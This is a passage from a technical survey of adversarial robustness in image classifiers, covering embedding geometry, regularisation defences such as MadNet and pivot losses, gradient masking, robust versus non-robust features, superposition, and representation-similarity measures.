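Tight clusters alone don't make a network robust, since standard networks reach neural collapse and still lose all their accuracy under PGD attacks. Researchers have nonetheless built many defences on the idea that if clusters are compact and well separated, an attacker has to move an embedding further to reach another cluster. That distance does matter, but only relative to how far a small change in the input can move the embedding.

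### Stretch and spread

Suppose two class centres lie 10 apart in embedding space and each class's embeddings lie about 0.1 from their centre. An attacker may change the input by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. If the network stretches that change by a factor of 40, the embedding moves 20, past the midpoint between the classes, which is about 5 away. If the network stretches it by a factor of 4, the embedding moves 2 and stays on its own side.

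The clusters are identical in both cases, so the outcome depends on the stretch. Making the clusters ten times looser would hardly matter, because an embedding that started 1 unit closer to the midpoint would still have 4 units to travel, which is far less than 20 and more than 2.

Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019), in *MadNet*, put this in a formula. They measure stretch with the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ, the embedding moves by roughly J(x)δ, so its movement is at most about ‖J(x)‖ · ‖δ‖. If η is the smallest distance between two embeddings of different classes, they conclude that a successful attack needs

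‖δ‖ ≥ η / ‖J(x)‖

Multiplying every embedding by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, as it should. The formula somewhat overestimates the minimum perturbation, because it uses the distance to another class, while the embedding only has to cross the boundary. In the example with a stretch of 40, it gives a minimum of about 0.25, but 0.125 is enough. It also assumes that the Jacobian at x stays accurate over the whole perturbation.

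A proof in *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) shows that the clean clusters reveal little about robustness. It uses four inputs, each a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The first number is 0.25 for both inputs of class 1 and 0.75 for both inputs of class 2. In a simple version of the network, one coordinate of the embedding falls linearly as the first number rises. The boundary between the classes is where the first number equals 0.5, so every input is 0.25 away from it.

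Alqithami then adds a narrow dip in that coordinate right beside the class 1 inputs and a narrow bump beside the class 2 inputs. Both are zero at the inputs themselves, so the embeddings, the spread, the loss and the perfect accuracy are all unchanged. But if the dip and bump each reach their full height within 0.01, adding 0.01 to the first number now flips all four predictions. Making them narrower brings the required change as close to zero as one likes. A penalty computed only from clean embeddings therefore cannot guarantee robustness, because it gives the robust and the fragile network the same score. (Alqithami does not claim that trained networks fail in this particular way.)

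Tight clusters do guarantee few errors on ordinary inputs if the class means are far enough apart. Let W be the average squared distance of embeddings from their class mean and d the smallest distance between two means. Alqithami shows that, with equally common classes, the nearest-mean rule is wrong on at most a fraction 4W/d² of inputs. In the example, this is 4 × 0.01/100, or 0.04%. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker deliberately picks an unusual input.

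### Pulling clean and perturbed embeddings together

One family of losses directly penalises the distance between an image's embedding and that of its perturbed version. *Manifold Regularized Deep Neural Networks Using Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Choi and Yoon, 2015) is an early example. It applied the penalty only after some ordinary training, since adversarial perturbations of an untrained network mean little. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network reached 89.84% natural accuracy, compared with 89.10% for the same architecture trained with dropout alone.

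Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, developed the idea as a defence. They trained on clean and perturbed images together and added to the cross-entropy

λ₂ · Σ ‖R(x′ᵢ) − R(xᵢ)‖₂²

where x′ᵢ is the perturbed version of xᵢ. In their pivot loss, the algorithm holds the clean embedding fixed and moves only the perturbed one towards it. A bidirectional version moves both and performed about equally well. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES, but compares embeddings where TRADES compares class probabilities. The "cascade" in the title refers to a further step, in which they add perturbed images computed with a multi-step attack on a network that already has adversarial training.

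A network can lower the pivot loss by shrinking all its embeddings. Halving every embedding in the example would halve the movement caused by the attack, but it would also halve the distance between the classes, so the network would be no more robust. As Na and colleagues raised λ₂ on CIFAR-10, accuracy on perturbed images rose and natural accuracy fell, and training broke down above 0.3. They attribute this to shrinking embeddings, which eventually make the classes overlap.

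Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, close the loophole by scaling every embedding E to length 1. Their method takes a source image x_s and a target image x_t of another class, and searches within the budget for the perturbation δ that brings the source's embedding closest to the target's. It then adds the penalty

max(0, m + ‖E(x_s + δ) − E(x_s)‖₂² − ‖E(x_s + δ) − E(x_t)‖₂²)

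The penalty is zero only if the attacked embedding is closer to its starting point than to the target by at least m in squared distance. The margin m was 0.2 on MNIST.

Both groups tested residual networks on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. BIM, the multi-step attack in the table, is PGD started from the original image.

| Experiment | Training | Unaltered | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues | Standard | 99.6% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
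| Na and colleagues | Adversarial, single-step | 99.6% | 94.5% | 60.2% |
| Na and colleagues | The same with pivot loss | 99.5% | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| Zhong and Deng | Standard | 99.6% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Zhong and Deng | Adversarial, single-step | 99.6% | 99.9% | 3.1% |
| Zhong and Deng | Triplet penalty | 99.5% | 96.8% | 98.7% |

The pivot loss clearly improved on single-step adversarial training, at least against these attacks. It also raised the number of images for which the C&W attack had to exceed the budget, from 46 to 82 out of 100. But both penalties use attacked images, so their success is little evidence about the effect of tightness itself. In a version of the network with two-dimensional embeddings, Na and colleagues noticed that the pivot loss also tightened the clean clusters, so tightness accompanied robustness there, but as a by-product of a penalty on something else.

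### Pushing the classes apart

Other defences target the clusters. Rozenberg and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 without choosing a target class, and found that trucks often became cars and dogs often became cats. In both cases the wrong class was the one with the nearest mean, which suggests moving the means apart as a defence. However, nearness may explain which wrong class an attack produces but not why the attack succeeds.

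Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) proposed a loss of this kind, called prototype conformity loss, in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. According to *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019), the loss confines each class's features to a convex region as far as possible from the regions of other classes. They apply it to intermediate layers and keep the usual classification loss at the output.

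MadNet combines class separation with a penalty on stretch. Its loss takes two images at a time, with embeddings z₁ and z₂:

CE₁ + CE₂ + (s − cos(z₁, z₂))² + V₁ + V₂ + 0.01 · (‖J(x₁)‖ + ‖J(x₂)‖)

CE is cross-entropy, and s is 1 if the images share a class and 0 if they do not, so the loss pushes embeddings of different classes towards right angles to each other. V is the average distance of embeddings from their class mean, computed over the current batch. The last term penalises the Jacobian.

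Rozenberg and colleagues measured separation with the Davies–Bouldin index. To calculate it, each class is compared with every other class by dividing the pair's combined spread by the distance between their centres. The index is the average of each class's largest ratio, and a lower score means better separation. Each component of the loss improved the index, and the complete loss had the best score by far. But in the example with centres 10 apart, the index is (0.1 + 0.1)/10 = 0.02 whether the stretch is 4 or 40, so it does not measure the stretch, which determines whether the attack succeeds.

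The results below are for CIFAR-10. The attacks were run on 1,000 test images that the network had classified correctly, and the results for them are the share it still classified correctly under attack. PGD used ten steps, and its larger budget, 0.02, is about 5/255.

| Test | Standard | Mustafa and colleagues | MadNet | Mustafa and colleagues, with adversarial training | MadNet, with adversarial training |
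|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.0% | 90.5% | 94.2% | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| FGSM, 0.04 | 16.3% | 56.3% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 0% | 60.1% | 68.8% | 75.7% | 85.0% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 0% | 39.3% | 55.2% | 58.5% | 60.2% |

Taken at face value, these figures show that a network never trained on adversarial examples kept more than half its accuracy under an attack that reduced the standard network's accuracy to zero. They would still not show that separation was responsible, because the attack results cover only networks trained with the complete loss, which includes the Jacobian penalty. MadNet also did not consistently outperform the earlier defence. On CIFAR-100, with a PGD budget of 0.01 and no adversarial training, MadNet scored 33.5% and the earlier defence scored 38.9%.

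### Hidden gradients

These numbers may overstate robustness. FGSM and PGD use the gradient to find perturbations, so they can miss a damaging one nearby if the network's gradients are tiny, random or misleading.

A small change to Alqithami's example shows how. Suppose the narrow dip starts 0.001 to the left of a class 1 input. The gradient at the input points right, towards the distant boundary at 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, an attack that starts at the input and follows the gradient moves right to 0.35, where the prediction is still correct, and misses the dip. A Jacobian penalty computed at the clean input, like MadNet's, would miss it too.

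Training against a weak attack can produce misleading gradients, because the network can lower its loss by making that attack useless. In Zhong and Deng's experiment, the network with single-step adversarial training was more accurate on FGSM images (99.9%) than on unaltered ones (99.6%), but its accuracy fell to 3.1% on BIM images.

On their triplet network, a single FGSM step lowered accuracy to 96.8%, but BIM lowered it only to 98.7%, even though it took about 80 steps of 1/255, enough to reach the edge of the budget. A multi-step attack that works properly should do at least as much damage as a single step. This suggests that the gradients gave BIM poor directions, and that the true robust accuracy is lower than either figure.

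Another warning sign is a network that resists attacks computed from its own gradients better than attacks computed on another network. Na and colleagues tested a single-step adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation budget of 16/255. It was 66.7% accurate on FGSM images computed on a standard network, and 82.7% accurate on those computed on a second network trained the same way as itself. Na and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had turned the gradient towards weaker perturbations.

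Rozenberg and colleagues ran a test of this kind on MadNet. They trained a ResNet-32 to copy its outputs, attacked the copy with PGD and tried the resulting images on the original. At a budget of 0.02, MadNet kept 95.7% of its accuracy, compared with 55.2% under direct PGD, so the transferred attack was weaker. They acknowledge that this does not rule out hidden gradients. The result is rather weak evidence against them, because the same procedure left a standard network at 57.8%, whereas direct PGD reduces such a network to zero. The strength of a transferred attack also depends on the source network. Na and colleagues found that multi-step perturbations from a standard network left their adversarially trained network at 55.8%, but those from a similarly trained network left it at 28.5%.

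Another MadNet result looks wrong for a different reason. When Rozenberg and colleagues removed the ℓ∞ limit from the C&W attack on MNIST, the version without adversarial training still classified 67.2% of the images correctly. An attacker with no limit could replace a 3 with a 7, so a working attack should succeed every time. C&W uses a constant to balance keeping the perturbation small against causing a misclassification, and the attacker normally searches for a good value. Rozenberg and colleagues fixed the constant in advance, and a poor value can make the attack produce a small change that doesn't cause a misclassification.

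All these defences predate AutoAttack, which lowered the reported robustness of nearly every defence that Croce and Hein tested. The figures from 2017 to 2019 are therefore best treated as upper bounds, and probably loose ones.

### Recent attempts

The idea returned in 2026. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, give each class its own block of embedding dimensions. With 512 dimensions and 100 classes, each class gets five. For an image of class y, the loss adds a penalty on activity outside that class's block:

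L_CE + λ · (1/|O_y|) · Σ hⱼ², summed over the dimensions j in O_y

Here h is the embedding and O_y is the set of dimensions outside the block. Samanta and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a prediction cannot change unless the embedding shifts by more than a certain margin. That margin corresponds to the distance of 5 in the example, but the proof does not limit how far a small change in the *input* can shift the embedding.

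The experimental results are consistent with this gap in the argument. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CCAR consistently beat standard training under Gaussian noise and FGSM. Under 20-step PGD it did no better than standard training, and Samanta and colleagues concede that the geometry does not resist iterative attacks. The penalty helped much more with wrong training labels. With 90% label noise on CIFAR-100, a linear classifier on CCAR's embeddings reached 74.21% accuracy, against 52.74% for standard training.

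From the start, Alqithami treats robustness as a separate question. Alqithami's method, CÆNL, is for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the images that people should label next. It penalises the logarithm of the ratio of within-class spread to between-class spread. On ImageNet-100, the most accurate version cut this ratio by a factor of about 2.5 compared with the same method without the penalty, and natural accuracy rose from 71.46% to 73.36%.

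AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 removed almost all of that accuracy. Alqithami tested twelve training methods without adversarial training, each six times, on all 5,000 validation images. No network classified more than one attacked image correctly. This is the cleanest test of the idea so far, because the clusters became measurably tighter and the attack was strong. However, networks without adversarial training usually score close to zero at 8/255 anyway, so the test could have missed a small benefit. Alqithami also found no overall advantage in an earlier pilot that used smaller budgets and a different penalty.

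## What do the features of an adversarially trained network encode?

Robustness depends on how far a small change in an image can move its embedding. A network that responded weakly to every change couldn't tell the classes apart, so adversarial training has to be selective, constraining which properties of an image the network may use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formalized and tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

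### Robust and non-robust features

Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Each coordinate of an embedding is a feature in this sense, apart from the scaling. Ilyas and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A useful feature correlates with the label: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
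- A robust feature stays correlated with the label under the worst perturbation within the budget: E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on unaltered images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse the correlation.

Suppose each input has two values. The first is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. If we multiply the second by 10, both features equal the label, so they are equally useful. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can only lower the first value from 1 to 0.8, but can change the second from 0.1 to −0.1. A classifier that adds the two scaled features gives a clean input a score of 2 and an attacked one a score of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is wrong. A classifier that used only the first feature would still classify the attacked input correctly.

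Standard training doesn't favour robust features over non-robust ones, because any useful feature lowers the loss. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features. Ignoring a non-robust feature can lower natural accuracy, but only when it carries information that no other feature supplies.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 and chose a target class for each training image. They used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to alter each image so that the network assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it as that class. They trained a new network from scratch on these images, which a person would consider badly mislabelled, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

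They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broader ones, using a budget of 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. Because the targets are random, almost nothing but the perturbation links an image to its new label, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class. In a published response, Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations also carry a small amount of robust information about the target, which may account for a little of the accuracy.

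The result in the last row is harder to explain away, because a network that had learned only shapes would score close to zero. Every dog in that training set is labeled "frog", so a dog's visible shape predicts the new label perfectly in training but gives the wrong answer in the test.

Ilyas and colleagues also filtered non-robust features out of the training data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network gave both nearly the same embedding. They labelled the altered image with the first image's class. Standard training on this "robust dataset" gave 85.40% natural accuracy and 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On the original images, standard training gave 0% robust accuracy and adversarial training gave 70.90%. Changing the training data alone can therefore make a network somewhat robust, though much less so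 than adversarial training.

On the same account, perturbations computed on one network often fool another because both have learned the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often the original network's perturbations fooled a standard network of that architecture. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared 36 models and found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks fool other networks more often than those computed on standard ones. This could be because adversarially trained networks rely on features that more networks share, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

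### Matching one image's embedding to another's

Engstrom and colleagues examined what the embeddings contain by working backwards from an embedding to an image. They took a starting image x₁ and a target image x₂, and used gradient descent to find the change δ that brings their embeddings together:

min over δ of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

Their main experiments compare two ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet, one standard and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The standard network's accuracy fell from 98.01% on natural images to 4.74% under PGD with the same budget, while the robust network's fell from 92.39% to 81.91%. The search ran for 10,000 steps, with a limit on δ too loose to matter in practice.

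In the standard network, the altered image ends up with almost the target's embedding but still looks like the starting image. Two pictures with nothing visibly in common can thus lie at nearly the same point in embedding space. In the robust network, the altered image comes to resemble the target. It is not an exact copy, but the main features are there, and the result is similar whether the search starts from another photograph or from random noise. The robust embedding therefore holds enough information to recover a rough picture. (Researchers have since used such inverted images to compare what different networks represent.)

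The robust network resists changes larger than 3, the budget it was trained on. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the search with δ confined to a ball around the starting image, and measured how close the embedding could get to the target's for each radius. The standard network's embedding came close within a short distance, while the robust network's stayed far away until the radius was much larger than 3. Even at small radii, where the match was poor, the altered image showed some recognisable traits of the target.

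Inversion also worked for images unlike the training data, including ImageNet classes that Restricted ImageNet leaves out and structured random patterns. Engstrom and colleagues also used inversion to interpolate between images. They mixed the embeddings of two images, λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂), and searched for an image with the mixed embedding. As λ varied, the robust network's images changed plausibly from one picture into the other, without the double-exposure look of averaged pixels.

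Researchers can examine single coordinates in a similar way, by altering an image to make one coordinate of its embedding as large as possible. With standard networks, this usually produces patterns that mean nothing to a person. Earlier researchers got better pictures by adding constraints that favour natural-looking images, but these constraints make it hard to know how much of the picture comes from the network. With robust networks, the same coordinate produced the same recognisable concept from different starting images without these constraints, and the test images with the highest values for that coordinate also showed the concept. Engstrom and colleagues could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph and leave the rest intact by stopping the alteration early.

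Apart from the test with a limited radius, this evidence is mostly pictures judged by eye. It supports the claim that robust features are more recognisable to people, but it doesn't show that a robust network uses them as people would. Reznik and colleagues' experiment with animals and vehicles suggests that the network often doesn't.

### Why a small budget has effects far away

On a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ2 budget of 3 spread evenly over all values changes each one by about two brightness steps. The training objective does not cover changes larger than this budget. But a network uses the same weights for every image. In the two-value example, a classifier that learns to ignore the second value will ignore it for all inputs, including those far from any training example.

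Ilyas and colleagues calculated this effect for a simple case in which each class is a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best standard classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ, so it relies most on directions in which the data vary little. For small enough budgets, adversarial training finds the same μ but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

Here I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. Suppose the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the means differ equally in both. The standard classifier gives the second direction 100 times the weight of the first. With 1/λ = 0.25, the learned variances become 1.46 and 0.31, and the second direction gets less than five times the weight of the first. This change in weights tilts the whole decision boundary, no matter how small the budget is.

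A deep network is more flexible and could in principle be robust near its training images and fragile elsewhere. This happens to some extent, since robust accuracy is much lower on test images than on training images. Engstrom and colleagues' results show that much of the effect still extends well beyond the budget, although they don't derive why. They describe robustness as a prior, which is a preference, built into training in advance, about which features the network learns. People ignore small ℓ2 changes, so a network trained to ignore them too should favour features that people can recognise.

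### Do robust features help on other tasks?

If robust features are more general, they should be useful for tasks the network never trained on. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this on 12 image collections, using four ResNet-based architectures trained on ImageNet. In fixed-feature transfer, they kept the network unchanged and trained only a new linear classifier on its embeddings. In full-network transfer, they continued training all the weights on the new task. The table shows six of the 12 collections.

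| New task | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Full network, standard | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.31% | 95.53% | 97.63% | 98.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.14% | 81.08% | 85.99% | 89.04% |
| Cars | 44.63% | 50.67% | 91.52% | 91.48% |
| Aircraft | 38.69% | 44.14% | 86.57% | 86.24% |
| Food | 65.79% | 69.26% | 88.64% | 89.12% |
| Flowers | 91.90% | 91.84% | 97.04% | 97.21% |

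Robust networks did better than standard ones on 11 of the 12 collections with fixed features and on 10 with full-network transfer, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Most of the full-network gains were around one percentage point or less. Each figure is the best result over several networks, and Salman and colleagues picked the robust results from a larger set because they tried many values of ε. Differences of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little, but selection can't explain a gain of 21 points on CIFAR-100.

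The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that a large ε destroys fine detail. If two classes differed in only one pixel, and by less than ε, a robust network would have learned to ignore the only difference between them. CIFAR images have little fine detail because they have to be enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to that size and enlarged them again, ε had much the same effect on every dataset as on CIFAR. The largest gains may therefore come as much from blurry images as from a general advantage of robust features.

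Accuracy on ImageNet still matters for transfer. Among six architectures trained with ε = 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10 after full-network transfer (R² = 0.97). Wider robust networks kept improving on new tasks, whereas wider standard networks levelled off or got worse. The benefit for object detection was small, with average precision on the PASCAL VOC benchmark rising from 52.80 to 53.87.

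Later work has examined whether robustness, like accuracy, carries over to new tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNets pretrained on ImageNet with and without labels. Those that were more vulnerable on ImageNet generally remained so when a new linear classifier used their features for another task. A theoretical result is consistent with this in a much simpler setting, where transformers with linear attention use examples in their input to learn to separate Gaussian clusters. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that adversarial pretraining gives robustness on unseen tasks, and that standard pretraining can't reach the optimum even with unlimited tasks and examples.

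### Feature purification

Ilyas and colleagues trace non-robust features to the data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, attribute them more to gradient descent. They argue that standard training already finds mostly good features but contaminates each one slightly, and that adversarial training removes this contamination rather than discarding whole features or learning new ones.

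In their theory, Allen-Zhu and Li assume that each input is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise. At every step, gradient descent slightly shifts each neuron's weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average. Besides its main pattern, the neuron gradually picks up a faint mixture of nearly all the patterns in the dictionary, which they call a dense mixture.

Suppose that a neuron's weights contain one of 10,000 patterns at full strength, plus a mixture of all 10,000 at a strength of 0.005 each. If the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the mixture has a length of 0.005 × √10,000 = 0.5. A natural input of length 1 contains few patterns, with random signs, so the mixture typically changes the neuron's response by only about 0.005. A perturbation of length 0.2 that points along the mixture changes the response by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1,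 or 20 times as much. The mixture barely affects natural accuracy, so standard training creates little pressure to remove it.

For data of this kind and a two-layer network, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training gives nearly perfect natural accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. They also prove that adversarial training with a simple one-step attack makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size.

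For real networks, they measured the absolute value of the cosine between each neuron's weights at different stages of training. If the purification theory is right, this value should be low (below about 0.2) between the random starting weights and the trained ones, and high (above about 0.8) between the weights after standard training and those after further adversarial training. AlexNet and ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 broadly fit this pattern. The second comparison is somewhat biased towards the theory, because adversarial training started from the standard network's weights. Still, a modest change to the weights raised the ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, while its natural accuracy fell from above 80% to above 65%.

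### Interference between features

Another explanation starts from a shortage of space. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions in embedding space can't all be at right angles. If feature i has direction vᵢ (of length 1) and strength aᵢ, reading off feature j from an embedding h gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

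The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose that feature j overlaps with 400 others by 0.05 each. A natural image might activate ten of them at strength 1, with random signs, which typically shifts the reading by about 0.16. An attacker who activates all 400 at strength 0.05, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, shifts it by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if feature j itself were fully present. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, by contrast, the patterns are at right angles, so the weakness arises without any overlap.

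Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so it depends on the arrangement of features as well as their number. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, and standard networks had about twice as much interference between features as robust ones.

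Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis see no explanation for this other than reduced superposition, but adversarial training may instead have confined the activations to fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped.

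Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best perturbation for a linear network with a narrow middle layer and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random directions. This agreement is expected, because in a linear network the gradient of the gap between two class scores is exactly the predicted direction. Their result on transfer is more informative. As the feature arrangements of separately trained networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%.

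They also found signs of the predicted pattern in vision transformers, a type of image network, after inserting a narrow layer before the last one. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), points out that this test correlates attacks with interference in the last layer and doesn't examine features in earlier layers. This is a serious gap because in networks that reach neural collapse, the last layer's class vectors form the same simplex with or without adversarial training, so interference between them can't explain why one network is robust and another fragile. If superposition is responsible, it must act earlier in the network. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

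### Adversarial examples that use no feature of the data

Some adversarial examples don't fit Ilyas and colleagues' account. In another response to their paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. A network trained on the perturbed images with their new labels learns almost nothing about ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and measures how common they are.

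Their method assumes that networks trained identically from different random starts learn the same features of the data but have different blind spots. For each network under attack, they trained four others and averaged the predicted probabilities of those four. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the averages for the original and perturbed images, and divided it by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the other networks also predict a different class, so the attack changed a feature of the data. A score near 0 means the attack exploited a bug, a blind spot specific to the attacked network.

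As a check, they repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets. Training on ordinary PGD images gave 62.0% accuracy on the normal test set, but training on images built to fool only one network gave 11.3%, close to guessing. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, about 95% of the ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label, while about 86% of the others went back to the correct one.

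The next table counts successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10.

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Share of successful attacks that are bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

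At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on the standard network changes features of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts. Attacks that exploit bugs dominate only at very small budgets. Adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack. Changing features of the data took an average ℓ2 perturbation of 1.61 against the robust network, compared with 0.38 against the standard one.

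Training can also reduce one weakness without reducing the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the network's weights during training instead of its inputs. At a budget of 1/255, it reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy to 79.1%. But the perturbation needed to change features of the data stayed at 0.38, so the features were no more robust.

Crawford and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the idea of a robust dataset. They rebuilt one and trained a standard network on it, which reached 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Bugs made up less than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255, so they explain little of the shortfall. The network was using non-robust features again. A feature depends on how a network processes an image as well as on the image itself, so filtering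 images through a robust network doesn't force the next network to process them the same way.

Features and bugs are hard to separate cleanly. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two, and their score measures only whether an attack transfers to similar networks. Stevinson and colleagues' experiments suggest that attacks can also transfer because networks pack their features together in similar ways. A high score could therefore reflect a weakness the networks share, even if the perturbation contains no pattern typical of the target class.

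## Do adversarially trained networks learn the same representation?

Two networks that share a weakness may also share the features behind it, or they may differ in most other respects. To find out, researchers compare how a layer from each network arranges the same inputs. They can't compare the embeddings number by number because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the seventh neuron in one network need not correspond to the seventh in another.

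### Measures of similarity

The most common measure is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). Feed the same N inputs to two layers, write each layer's embeddings as a matrix with one row per input, and subtract the average from every column. For the resulting matrices R and R′,

CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖²_F / (‖RᵀR‖_F · ‖R′ᵀR′‖_F)

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA can also be computed from the inner products between the embeddings of every pair of inputs. Each layer gives a list of N² inner products, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A score of 1 means the two layers arrange the inputs in exactly the same shape.

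Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling all the embeddings of a layer leaves CKA unchanged. This is reasonable, since the next layer could undo any of these changes. But directions with a large spread dominate the score, which is a more serious limitation. Suppose one network's embeddings vary along two uncorrelated directions, with ten times the standard deviation along the first, and another network's embeddings are the same except that they lack the second direction. CKA is then 100/√(100² + 1²), or 0.99995, even if the missing direction separated cats from dogs.

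CKA also depends only on how the networks embed the sampled inputs. In Alqithami's example with four inputs, the robust and the fragile network embed the clean inputs identically, so their CKA is exactly 1.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared CKA with three other measures. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of embeddings to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining gap:

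min over Q of ‖RQ − R′‖_F

Q is any rotation or reflection, and both matrices first get a norm of 1. Klabunde and colleagues turn the distance d into a similarity score, (2 − d)/2. In the example with the missing direction, d is about 0.10 and the score is 0.95, so the loss shows up more clearly than under CKA. (The distance can't exceed √2, so this score never falls below about 0.29.)

Neighbour overlap is more local. For each input, it takes the ten nearest inputs in each of the two layers being compared, then divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If the lists share five inputs, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Shuffling the images within every class could leave CKA high but would sharply reduce neighbour overlap. The last measure, representation topology divergence, compares topological features such as the clusters and loops that the points form.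 It has no fixed scale, so only its trends can be interpreted.

### Layers within one network

Adversarial training makes the layers of a network more alike. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare every pair of layers on unaltered images. They trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They also trained ResNet-50s with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNette and on ImageWoof, a subset of ImageNet made up of ten dog breeds.

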